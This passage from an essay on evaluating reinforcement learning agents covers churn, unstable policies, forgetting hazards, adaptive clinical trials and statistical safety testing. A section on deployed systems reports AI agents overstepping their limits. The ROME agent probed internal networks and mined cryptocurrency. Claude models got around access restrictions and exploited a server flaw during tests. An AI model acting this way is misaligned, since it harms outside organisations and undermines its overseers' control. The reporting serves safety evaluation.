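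Churn is also a hidden form of exploration. DoubleDQN updates its network once every 16 frames, so it plays with more than 1,100 versions of its network in a five-minute game at 60 frames per second. Schaul and colleagues set ε to 0 after the first 2 per cent of training, and the agent still learned well in many games. When they also made it act with a copy of the network refreshed only every 120,000 frames, its performance collapsed in most games.

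An agent with ε = 0 may therefore still be exploring while it learns. The exploration term defined earlier would be zero for this agent, because its last behaviour policy is already greedy. Freezing the agent can still change its results, because a single network then plays the whole game. If that network gets stuck in a loop, no further update can get it out.

### Good and bad networks one update apart

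Churn counts changes in actions but doesn't measure their effect on return, which Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*. They took 600 policies from training runs of three algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, on simulated robots. For each policy, they computed 1,000 alternative next updates, each from a different batch of data, and tested the resulting policies without random actions. The simulation was deterministic and the robots always started from the same position, so differences in return came only from the update.

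For many policies, up to roughly 10 per cent of possible updates produced less than half the usual return. The failing robots collected reward at almost the same rate as the successful ones until a sudden misstep, after which a two-legged walker fell over, or a running robot got stuck in a position where it earned little. Policies with the same average return could differ greatly in how often an update ruined them. In one pair of hopping robots, the fragile policy had a curved, sometimes faster gait, and the stable one hopped upright.

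A training curve can hide these failures. Suppose a robot's return is usually 4,000, but one update in ten produces a policy with a return of only 1,000. A curve that averages over 100 consecutive policies will usually stay within 200 points of 3,700, so it looks steady. During training, each bad policy lasts only until the next update. But the developer has a 10 per cent chance of freezing a bad policy at the end, and the deployed robot would then earn about 1,000 in every episode.

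Averaging across training runs hides failures in the same way. Patterson and colleagues plotted 30 agents that learned the same simple maze with the same algorithm, and their individual curves varied widely around the average. If each run collapses temporarily at a different time, the average return is only slightly lower, even though no agent performed steadily at that level.

Rahn and colleagues advise against simply deploying the last policy, and they also tested a way to make a policy more stable. Before accepting an update, their procedure simulates many possible further updates and rejects the original update if the worst of the resulting returns are too low. After 40 updates, policies trained this way were less prone to large drops in return than those trained with ordinary TD3. The procedure requires many test episodes for every update, so a developer with only a physical robot could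 hardly use it.

In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) looked for a method that needs less computation. They trained PPO agents to predict the distribution of possible returns instead of just the average, and penalised states where extreme returns were likely. They then measured how much the return varied after one more update. The table gives the standard deviation, averaged over ten training runs of 60 million steps.

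| Simulated robot | PPO | Rejecting risky updates | Penalising extreme returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the variation by about 75 per cent for Hopper and Walker2D, but increased it by 56 per cent for HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that PPO was already stable on HalfCheetah because its value estimates tracked the real returns more closely than on the other robots. This explanation is tentative because the study covered only four robots. The results confirm that large swings after a single update still occur with a widely used algorithm, and that no method tested was the most stable on every robot.

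The training method also affects how large a change to its weights a policy can tolerate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares PPO with evolutionary methods, which search for good networks by testing randomly altered copies. The experimenters made increasingly large random changes to the weights of trained networks until half of 64 altered copies failed the task. Networks from an evolution strategy tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's networks did, depending on the definition of failure. The comparison excludes checkpoints that did not solve their task, which were 27 per cent of PPO's checkpoints from the last five tasks and 3 per cent of a genetic algorithm's.

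The checkpoint with the best test score may not be the best checkpoint, because a high score may be luck. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), agents learned to balance a pole on a real moving cart, and each checkpoint was tested once during training. The most promising checkpoints then had five more tests of up to four minutes each, from random starting positions. The checkpoint with the best first score did not always do best in the longer tests.

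### Forgetting a hazard after learning to avoid it

An agent that avoids a hazard may forget about it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains how this happens in DQN, which learns from batches drawn from a store of recent experience. Once the agent stops having accidents, new safe steps gradually replace the old accidents in the store. If 10 accidents remain among 100,000 stored steps, a batch of 32 has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of including one.

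Once the last accident leaves the replay buffer, no training data keeps the network's value estimates for dangerous actions low, and updates for other states can raise them. A tabular agent does not have this problem, because each update changes only one entry in its table. A larger penalty for accidents does not solve the problem, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the accident.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to demonstrate the effect. A player moves left or right on a slope, earns more reward higher up, and dies if it goes over the top edge. DQN quickly learned a good policy that avoided the edge, but with further training it switched to always moving right, and the player died. In a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, DQN's failure rate levelled off above zero.

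Replaying the accidents more often did not help. Lipton and colleagues had more success with a second network, trained on separate collections of safe and dangerous states, that predicted whether an accident was near. The agent subtracted a penalty proportional to this prediction. On the slope, every agent with the second network stopped dying within 14 runs. The results on Atari games were less consistent. In Asteroids the agent earned more and died less often than ordinary DQN, but in Seaquest it earned more and died about as often.

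Freezing prevents further forgetting, which probably explains why it made the Pong agent safer. But it also stops an agent from relearning what it has already forgotten. A DQN agent on the slope that has just begun to walk over the edge can relearn the danger if it keeps learning, because its new accidents enter the store. If a developer freezes its network at that moment, the agent will walk over the edge in every episode.

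## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the agents described so far had their accidents in simulation. When an agent learns in a clinic, on someone's phone or on a company's servers, its accidents can harm real people and machines. Researchers can rarely rerun such a case with one setting changed, so these cases provide weaker evidence about causes than the gridworlds do.

### Patients inside a trial and after it

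A clinical trial that compares treatments is a bandit problem in which each treatment is an option and a patient's recovery is the reward. Online return corresponds to the results of patients in the trial, and greedy return corresponds to the results of patients whom doctors treat after the trial ends, based on its conclusion.

The standard clinical trial design gives each treatment to an equal share of patients, whatever the early results. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a statistician's history of the field, criticises researchers who keep assigning patients to treatments that are doing badly and avoid the ethical problem by not looking at the results. An adaptive design uses results as they arrive to assign more new patients to the treatments that are doing well.

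*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) compared the two approaches by simulating each design 10,000 times. In its simplest setting, the trial has 148 patients, and a standard treatment works for 30 per cent of patients and a new one for 50 per cent. Power is the chance that the final statistical test finds the new treatment better.

| Design | Share of patients given the better treatment | Average successes in the trial | Power |
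|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 50% | 59.2 | 80.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 69% | 64.9 | 79.5% |
| UCB | 72% | 66.0 | 79.9% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36.4% |

Thompson sampling picks treatments at random, favouring those more likely to be the best given the results so far. UCB, the rule described earlier, adds a bonus for treatments with few patients. The Gittins index scores each treatment by combining its record with the value of learning more about it, and the next patient gets the treatment with the highest score.

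The Gittins design had 11 more successes than equal allocation, and 4 fewer than if every patient had received the better treatment. But it gave the standard treatment to only 19 patients on average, too few for a reliable comparison. UCB had 7 more successes than equal allocation, with almost the same statistical power. The power comparison slightly favours UCB because, when the two treatments were equally good, 6.2 per cent of its trials wrongly found the new one better, compared with 5.2 per cent under equal allocation.

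Despite its low power, the Gittins design usually found the better treatment. It stopped giving patients that treatment in only 0.35 per cent of the simulated trials, though in most of the others it did not collect enough evidence to prove the treatment was better. If doctors adopted whichever treatment came out ahead, the design's simple regret would be close to zero, but if they required a significant test result, they would keep the old treatment after nearly two-thirds of such trials. They have reason to require one, since a new treatment that is no better than the old one would come out ahead about half the time by chance, and it may have side effects or cost more.

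The Gittins design also tends to exaggerate the new treatment's advantage. A treatment with an unlucky start gets few further patients, so its estimated success rate often stays too low. Villar and colleagues found that this bias was largest for the inferior treatment, which makes the other one look better by comparison.

### How many people will use the result

The best design depends on how many patients will be treated after the trial. Suppose that doctors adopt the new treatment only if the test is significant, and that N patients fall ill later. The expected number of successes is then

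successes in the trial + N × (0.3 + 0.2 × power)

The table applies this formula to three of the designs.

| Design | 20 future patients | 500 future patients | 100,000 future patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 68 | 290 | 46,239 |
| UCB | 75 | 296 | 46,046 |
| Gittins index | 78 | 257 | 37,350 |

UCB overtakes the Gittins design at about 48 future patients, and equal allocation overtakes UCB at about 3,400. The second figure is very rough because it depends on a one-percentage-point difference in power, which is only slightly larger than the simulation error.

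*A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* argues that when a trial includes a large share of all the patients who have a disease, the priority should be to treat those patients well, because few others will benefit from the results. Villar and colleagues simulated such a trial with 80 patients and four treatments, whose success rates ran from 30 to 60 per cent. Equal allocation averaged 36.0 successes with a power of 30 per cent. The Whittle index, a version of the Gittins index for a fixed number of patients, averaged 42.7 successes with a power of 10 per cent. Equal allocation therefore averaged nearly seven fewer successes, and its test would still probably have missed a real difference between treatments.

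With several treatments and enough patients, a design can improve on equal allocation in both patient successes and power. In another simulation, one of four treatments worked for 50 per cent of patients and the other three, including the standard one, worked for 30 per cent. Equal allocation among 423 patients gave 148 successes and a power of 81 per cent. A "controlled Gittins" design assigned every fourth patient to the standard treatment and used the Gittins index to allocate the rest. It gave 182 successes and a power of 92.5 per cent. Equal allocation assigned half the patients to two new treatments that were no better than the standard one, and the controlled design moved most of those patients to the more effective treatment.

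*Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a practical guide, gives similar advice. It suggests assigning a fixed share of participants to the standard treatment and allocating the rest adaptively among the others, but using equal or only mildly adaptive allocation when there are just two treatments. It also warns that designs with better results for each participant may need more participants on average. It is therefore hard to settle whether adaptive allocation is worthwhile in general. Korn and Freidlin concluded in 2011 that it offers participants little or no benefit, but *A historical note* responds that their conclusion depends on assumptions about the trial, and that the trial's phase and the disease's frequency and severity can change the answer.

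### Adaptive trials with real patients

In 2015, Villar and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet applied the bandit model to an actual clinical trial. Less extreme methods were already in use. Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, found 65 trials up to October 2023 whose designers planned to adjust the chance of receiving each treatment as results came in. The first dated from 1985 and the next four from 2003.

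Most of these trials adapted cautiously. Some 88 per cent began with a period before any adjustment, and 51 per cent restricted how the allocation could change. *Randomized adaptive assessment of post COVID syndrome treatments (RAPID)* describes a similarly cautious German-designed trial of treatments for long-lasting symptoms after COVID-19. The trial allocates patients equally until the first 150 have reached day 56, then favours the more effective treatment while maintaining a minimum statistical power. Patients who join during that wait also have an equal chance of either treatment, so slow results reduce the benefit to early participants. The median time to observe an outcome was also 56 days in the trials that Wilson and colleagues reviewed.

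I-SPY2, a long-running breast cancer trial, uses adaptive allocation to find drugs likely to succeed in a larger phase 3 trial (Norwood, Yau and colleagues, 2026, *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*). A wrongly chosen drug would therefore be tested again before most patients received it, which makes some loss of certainty in the first trial easier to accept.

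Wilson and colleagues report that the trials used 22 per cent fewer patients on average than their planned maximum, and that none gave an excessive share of patients an ineffective treatment. However, 85 per cent of the designs combined adaptive allocation with other changes, such as stopping early, which can also reduce the number of patients. More than half of the trials with results did not adequately report how the allocation had changed, and no one can observe how the same patients would have fared under equal allocation. The real trials show that adaptive allocation is workable, but the best estimates of its benefits and drawbacks still come from simulations.

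### A toothbrushing app that kept learning

Some services keep learning for as long as they are in use and never switch to a fixed policy. Oralytics is a phone app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang et al., 2024) reports on a trial of the app with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient took part for 70 days between September 2023 and July 2024. Twice a day, a learning algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, based on the person's recent brushing, recent prompts and use of the app. Sensors in an electric toothbrush measured the brushing that followed. Every Sunday, the algorithm used everyone's data to update a single shared policy.

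The policy chose at random throughout whether to send a prompt, and the designers kept the probability of sending one away from 0 and 1 so that they could analyse the effect of prompts afterwards. The greedy policy therefore never ran, and participants experienced only the behaviour policy. About five people joined every two weeks, so those who joined late received prompts from a policy that had learned from earlier participants.

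Trella, Nahum-Shani and others had planned for failures. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, sort problems into three levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Harms the participant's experience or the scientific value of the data | Far too many prompts |
| Yellow | Prevents the algorithm from learning or adapting to the person | Missing data about app use |
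| Green | Needs a record so that analysts can allow for it later | A failed request between two parts of the system |

Red and yellow problems triggered an immediate email to the engineers. As a fallback, the system prepared a schedule each morning for the following 70 days, so a phone could keep sending prompts if the server failed. If the algorithm could not prepare a schedule in the usual way, it chose each prompt with probability 0.5. It also left faulty data out of its updates so that one bad record would not affect later decisions for everyone.

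The fallbacks were needed. The learning service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. As more people joined, the number of data requests exceeded a limit and some requests returned no data. On another occasion, part of the system timed out waiting for the algorithm's reply and sent some participants blank schedules. Staff saw on a dashboard that few people had any prompts, and the engineers fixed the fault the next business day.

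Exploration caused none of these faults. The outages would also have affected a frozen policy on the same servers, so comparing online and greedy return in a simulator would not have revealed them.

In early 2024, Trella and colleagues reported that the algorithm had caused no red problems, but an engineering error elsewhere in the system spoiled the data of 7 of the 79 participants.

The monitoring also missed a weakness in the design. For all 70 days, the app timed its prompts by the usual brushing times participants had given at the start. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined 1,808 half-day periods in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed, and found that the participant had brushed before the prompt arrived in 47.6 per cent of them. The monitoring raised no alert because the software was working as designed.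 The algorithm could learn whether to send a prompt but not when, and switching off its exploration would not have changed the timing. Gullapalli and colleagues are now running a new randomised trial in which the app also learns when each person brushes.

### Did the app learn?

Totals reported by Gullapalli and colleagues imply that participants brushed in about 54 per cent of the periods with a prompt and 57 per cent of those without. The algorithm may have sent more prompts to people who were brushing badly, so this raw comparison doesn't show that prompts discouraged brushing. Analysts can use the recorded probabilities to correct for this.

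An estimate can also rise by chance. Trella and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had really learned if a prompt helped in each of 16 situations. For each one, they reran the trial 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no effect in that situation. For people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app, the estimated benefit of evening prompts in the real trial rose well above the simulated estimates. For poor brushers who had received more prompts, the estimated benefit of morning prompts also rose during the trial, but the simulations produced similar rises by chance.

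This trial produced a single learning history, whereas researchers with a simulator can train 20 agents and compare their curves. The check by Trella and colleagues is a good substitute for repeated runs, but it covers only what the algorithm learned about particular situations. It does not measure the value of the final policy, which was never frozen and tested on new participants.

### New films and cautious recommendations

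Recommendation services have to keep exploring because new songs, films and products keep arriving. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025), Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues studied this problem in a simulation built from about a million film ratings. The old policy could recommend 800 films, and the new policy could recommend those and 200 more. A neural network simulated the viewers' reactions, so the experiment is not evidence of what happens to real viewers.

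A new policy counted as safe if it earned at least 95 per cent of the old policy's average reward. Existing methods that encouraged exploration often broke this rule. Safe OPG, which used recorded data to calculate a cautious lower estimate of the new policy's reward, nearly always kept to the rule but hardly ever recommended a new film.

This is partly because the estimate reweights the rewards from films that the old policy recommended, and there are no such records for the new films. Every recommendation of a new film therefore counts as earning nothing. A policy that otherwise copied the old one could give new films at most about 5 per cent of its recommendations before it appeared unsafe, and less after allowing for uncertainty.

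Kiyohara and colleagues' second method deploys several policies in turn. When earlier policies do better than the safety rule requires, the method uses this margin to relax the restriction and try more new films. Each deployment also provides records of films that the old policy never showed.

### Unauthorised actions during training

Language models that act as agents can run programs and use networks, so their mistakes in training can affect real computers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' paper on Alibaba's ROME agent, reports that while ROME was learning software tasks by reinforcement learning, it tried to reach parts of the company's internal network, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. None of these actions was part of the tasks or needed to complete them.

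The first sign was a set of firewall alerts, which the developers initially suspected came from a faulty configuration or an outside attack. The alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the developers compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

The training curves had shown no sign of the problem. The firewall provided a separate safety signal, although it could record only the kinds of traffic it had been set up to detect. The developers then created training tasks with hidden security hazards, along with examples of how to complete them safely.

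*Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but the incident had no control group, which would have required running the model from before reinforcement learning on the same tasks the same number of times. Training involves many attempts, so even a very rare action may well appear at least once. The incident alone therefore cannot show whether training made the behaviour more common or only gave it more opportunities to occur.

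The account also doesn't give the number of affected episodes, so readers cannot calculate a cost rate. To estimate how much the agent improved or worsened, they would need both that number and the equivalent for the final model, tested with the same tasks, tools and network restrictions.

### Tests that cause harm

Evaluating a model after its learning has stopped can also cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's language model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The cases included submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token, and using a software flaw to run commands on a server.

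Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. They occurred in evaluations and internal use, so they do not form a learning curve that would show whether Claude behaved better or worse during training. They do show that testing a model can have consequences. As with the water treatment plant, harm from tests belongs in the total harm over training and use.

In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

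If the runs were independent, 9 harmful runs out of 43 is consistent with a true rate of about 10 to 36 per cent. More tests would narrow this range, but at the observed rate another 30 would have produced about six more harmful runs. The tests also covered only one type of task, using a model without its usual safeguards, so the observed rate is a poor estimate of the rate among ordinary users.

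Testers can avoid this harm by disconnecting models from the internet. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests less realistic. A model that behaves well on copies of websites may still misuse real ones, just as the agents trained with a shield did worse when it was removed.

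### Counting incidents

The number of known incidents depends on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases. It missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and one of these contained the fourth.

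Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as serious. The useful denominator for an accident rate is the number of runs in which the model could have done the harm, which the search did not establish. A rate of four in 481 million would be misleading, because a model without a connection cannot break into an outside system. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, but an address can appear in a transcript without a live connection.

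Developers also choose what to disclose. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names from its October report, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Another developer may never search its records, or may search them and publish nothing. A company with several published incidents may therefore have a safer system than one with none, so nobody can rank the two from the published cases alone.

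## How to evaluate both phases

A developer who trains an agent can collect comparable evidence from both phases, whereas published incidents cannot be used to rank two systems. The developer's main task is to decide, before training starts, what to record, because much of that data cannot be reconstructed later.

### Before training starts

The developer should first write down whether the agent will keep learning after deployment. If it will, the main result is the record of its performance while learning; otherwise, it is the performance of the frozen policy in tests. An agent that is updated every month falls between these cases, because each update produces a new policy, and tests of the March version are weak evidence about the April version.

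The plan should also state whether exploration and safeguards will stay on when the agent is in use, roughly how many episodes it will run, and how much harm is acceptable. Without a plan, a developer can look at the results first and then emphasize the phase in which the agent did better.

Reward and safety cost need separate columns in a results table because a combined score can hide safety failures. Suppose one delivery robot earns 100 points per episode but loses 10 for a collision, while another earns 90 and has no collisions. Both have a combined score of 90. Ray and colleagues write that a designer cannot check in advance which penalty matches a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

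Even with separate columns, an agent can look safe because it quits early. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for organisations that buy a trained agent they can run but not inspect. An episode fails if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its cost budget, so quitting early doesn't help and good performance can't make up for a violation. The share of episodes that pass is a useful third column, but it can't replace the other two because it counts a robot that stood still and a robot that hit someone as the same failure.

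### Logging the training run

The training log should cover everything the agent did on real equipment. Some recent papers do not meet this standard even in simulation. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports results only from test episodes, ten after each training update, so its violation counts exclude violations during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) instead keeps a running total of violations over each run of 500,000 steps, which is the better approach for a developer whose robot can break things.

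The operator should also log each intervention, including resets and aborted runs, and the reason for it. If an operator stops a robot just before it hits a shelf, the record contains no collision, although the agent was about to cause one. Simulators often make a similar intervention that is easy to miss. They cut off long episodes and return the agent to the start, which Patterson and colleagues compare to picking up a robot that is stuck in a corner. They ran one algorithm on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per episode. Short limits made the agent look better on average and more consistent than it was.

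Developers should also keep the runs that failed and the runs they used for tuning. Patterson and colleagues note that scientists who study rats in mazes often exclude animals that do badly, because they know of genes that cause poor performance. Nobody has comparable knowledge of learning agents, so a failed run is evidence about the method.

### Choosing checkpoints in advance

The developer should decide before training which checkpoints to freeze, for example those at 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of training and a few more from the last updates. The widely spaced checkpoints show progress over training. Several late ones are needed because a single update can ruin a good policy, and one checkpoint would not reveal that.

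Choosing a checkpoint by its score biases that score upward. Suppose 20 checkpoints all fail in 10 per cent of episodes, and the developer tests each one on ten episodes. About seven of them will have no failures by luck. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), a review of how researchers test agents on Atari games, points out that the best score in training overestimates an agent's best performance. It recommends a second, independent test of the chosen checkpoint. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, using ten episodes to choose one checkpoint from each training run and then another 1,000 to test it.

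### Testing with exploration and safeguards on and off

The developer should test each frozen checkpoint twice, once with exploration on at the rate used at the end of training and once with it off. Tsai and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on their quadcopter. If the agent trained with a safeguard, the developer should repeat both tests in simulation without the safeguard. All four tests should use the training environment.

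The table gives invented results for a warehouse robot that was trained with exploration and a safeguard, then deployed without either. Each row after the first is based on 1,000 episodes.

| Measurement | Collisions per 1,000 episodes | Change from the row above | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all of training | 20 | | |
| Last checkpoint, exploration on, safeguard on | 4 | −16 | The agent had learned |
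| Last checkpoint, exploration off, safeguard on | 1 | −3 | Exploration stopped |
| Last checkpoint, exploration off, safeguard off | 31 | +30 | The safeguard was gone |
| In use, exploration off, safeguard off | 35 | +4 | The surroundings were different |

The robot had 15 more collisions per 1,000 episodes in use than in training, and nearly all of the increase came from removing the safeguard. A developer who saw only the first and last rows might have blamed the new surroundings and spent months making the simulator more realistic.

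Two of the changes are too small to interpret. With 1,000 episodes in each row, the differences between 31 and 35 and between 4 and 1 could easily be due to chance.

The size of each effect can also depend on the order of the rows. Suppose the remaining combination, with exploration on and the safeguard off, gave 50 collisions. Exploration would then add 3 collisions with the safeguard and 19 without it, as expected if the safeguard blocks most dangerous random moves. No single figure describes the effect of exploration in that case, so the developer should publish all four results.

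If checkpoints a few updates apart give very different results, learning is unstable and the last checkpoint may be good or bad by luck. If the agent did much better in its last training episodes than the frozen checkpoint does with the same exploration and safeguard, it may have relied on continued updates, for instance to get out of loops. If every test looks good but people are still getting hurt, the most likely explanations are that conditions in use differ from those in the tests or that nobody recorded the kind of harm involved.

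### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes. The chance that it gets through n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Forty episodes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 7 per cent, because a policy that fails that often would do this one time in 20. To lower this limit to one failure in 1,000 episodes, a developer needs about 3,000 failure-free episodes.

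GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which generalizes this calculation to tests with some failures. The table gives the upper limit on the failure rate.

| Failures observed | 40 episodes | 300 episodes | 3,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 2.1% | 0.21% |

The familiar margin of error based on the normal distribution is unreliable when failures are rare. After 40 episodes without a failure, it gives a failure rate of zero, plus or minus zero.

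GS and colleagues also distinguish the confidence level from the failure rate that a buyer will accept. A buyer who accepts failures in up to 5 per cent of episodes needs 45 episodes without a failure for 90 per cent confidence and 59 for 95 per cent. A reported figure of "95 per cent" is therefore of little use to the buyer unless the report specifies whether it is the confidence level or the success rate.

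The bound holds only if the episodes are independent, so GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new random disturbances for each one. In a deterministic simulator with a fixed starting state, a greedy policy repeats the same episode exactly, so 40 tests give no more information than one.

Machado and colleagues showed the danger of memorisation with a program called the Brute, which looks for a good sequence of actions and memorises it. In the game Asterix it scored 6,909 points, compared with 3,501 for DQN. They then made the game ignore the player's choice and repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Adding randomness to a test in this way exposes a memorised sequence. Delays and sensor errors like those the agent will meet in use are a better choice than replacing some of its actions with random ones, which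 would bring back the exploration that the developer had just switched off.

### More episodes or more training runs

Test episodes measure one policy, so they provide almost no information about what the same method would produce with a different random seed.

When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on a simple navigation task called PuddleWorld, about 5 per cent of runs ended with very poor agents. An experiment with ten runs would include no such failure about 60 per cent of the time. In a cliff task, a small share of DQN agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode. Testing one of the good agents for a million episodes would not reveal that DQN sometimes produces agents that jump.

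The formula for clean episodes also applies to clean runs. If ten training runs all produce safe policies, up to 26 per cent of future runs could still produce unsafe ones. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses ten runs for each method, with 1,000 test episodes per run. If all 10,000 episodes were clean, a developer could be confident that those ten policies rarely fail, but the 26 per cent limit on bad runs would not change.

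A developer who will deploy one frozen policy should spend most of the evaluation budget on testing that policy, while one who will retrain the agent for every customer, or who recommends the method to others, needs more training runs. The number needed varies by task. With ten runs, Tomilin and colleagues could estimate the average final score to within about 5 per cent on two of their tasks, but only to within about 30 per cent on three others.

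The average over runs also hides the worst ones. If nine runs have 2 violations each and the tenth has 182, the mean is 20, although no run had close to 20. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports the lowest safety rate of any run and the largest violation in any episode, and other papers could easily do the same. With more runs, a developer can report the average of the worst 10 per cent of runs, known as the conditional value at risk.

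*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* uses shaded bands to show the standard error of the mean over ten runs, a practice that Patterson and colleagues advise against. With ten runs, a band of one standard error either side of the average contains the true mean only about two-thirds of the time. The band also narrows as runs are added, even if one run in ten still goes badly wrong. For readers who care about individual agents, Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, which estimates the range that contains, say, 90 per cent of all agents the method would produce. Its width does not shrink to zero as runs are added.

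### Adding up the harm

Once both phases have a violation count, a developer can combine them for N episodes of use:

total harm = training violations + failure rate × N

Suppose method A causes 100 violations in training and produces a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes. Method B causes 10 violations in training, but its policy fails twice in 1,000.

| Episodes of use | Total for method A | Total for method B |
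|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 110 | 30 |
| 90,000 | 190 | 190 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,100 | 2,010 |

The ranking reverses at 90,000 episodes, the difference in training violations (90) divided by the difference in failure rates (0.001). A hospital robot that makes 20 trips a day would take more than 12 years to reach that number, while a fleet of 1,000 would take less than five days.

The result depends on the training plan. If the developer has to retrain the agent for each of 20 sites, training produces 2,000 violations with method A and 200 with method B, and method A becomes better only after 1.8 million episodes in total. If training takes place entirely in a simulator, its violations harm nobody and method A is better from the first episode.

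The reversal point is also sensitive to errors in the failure rates. If method B's true rate were 1.5 failures in 1,000 episodes, the reversal would come at 180,000 episodes. A developer would need about 23,500 test episodes of each policy for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between one and two failures in 1,000. On real equipment, those tests would cause about 70 violations in total, far more than method B caused in training, so the comparison has to include harm from testing.

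The formula assumes a constant failure rate. If the agent keeps learning, the developer has to replace the last term with a forecast of violations over time, and that forecast may be little better than a guess.

### Harm that cannot be traded

The sum treats all violations as interchangeable. Eckel and colleagues criticize summed costs in general for giving rare severe events the same weight as frequent mild ones. A developer can assign weights, so that a broken arm counts as 500 scratched shelves, which at least makes the judgement visible. But the weights don't make that judgement acceptable to the person with the broken arm, who may be a test engineer, while future customers benefit from the better policy.

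The calculation also assumes that the project survives its training phase. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Policy Control* that an agent that violates safety constraints in a high-stakes setting must be taken offline, which ends its learning. Suppose each training violation has a 1 per cent chance of ending the project. Method B, with 10 violations, would then have a 90 per cent chance of finishing training. Method A, with 100, would have a 37 per cent chance, so its safer policy would probably never be used.

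For severe and irreversible harm, a limit set in advance for each phase is therefore more suitable than a sum. The developer rejects any method that cannot meet the limits and uses the sum to choose among the rest. Prinster and colleagues' method adjusts the policy to meet a risk tolerance that the user declares before deployment, but this tolerance limits average loss. A tolerance of 1 per cent permits about ten violations in 1,000 uses, which is reasonable if the violations are wrong answers but unacceptable if they are deaths.

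A limit on deaths would have to be so low that testing could hardly confirm it. Showing that a policy causes fewer than one death in 100,000 episodes takes about 300,000 episodes without a death. For harm this severe, the developer also needs a physical or mathematical reason to believe that the agent cannot cause it, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone.

The limit should apply to particular harms that the developer names, whether or not other actions are reversible. Some researchers have proposed a simpler rule, that an agent is safe if it can always undo what it has done. Ray and colleagues object that this rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a surgical robot would not be allowed to remove a tumour.

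### What published guidance recommends

Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score of the last training episodes at several points in a run, without separate tests. In their experiments, they averaged the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. They argue that a test after learning rewards agents that play badly throughout training and well only afterwards, while they want agents that improve continually. They also mention that ε-greedy policies tend to score higher than greedy ones on Atari.

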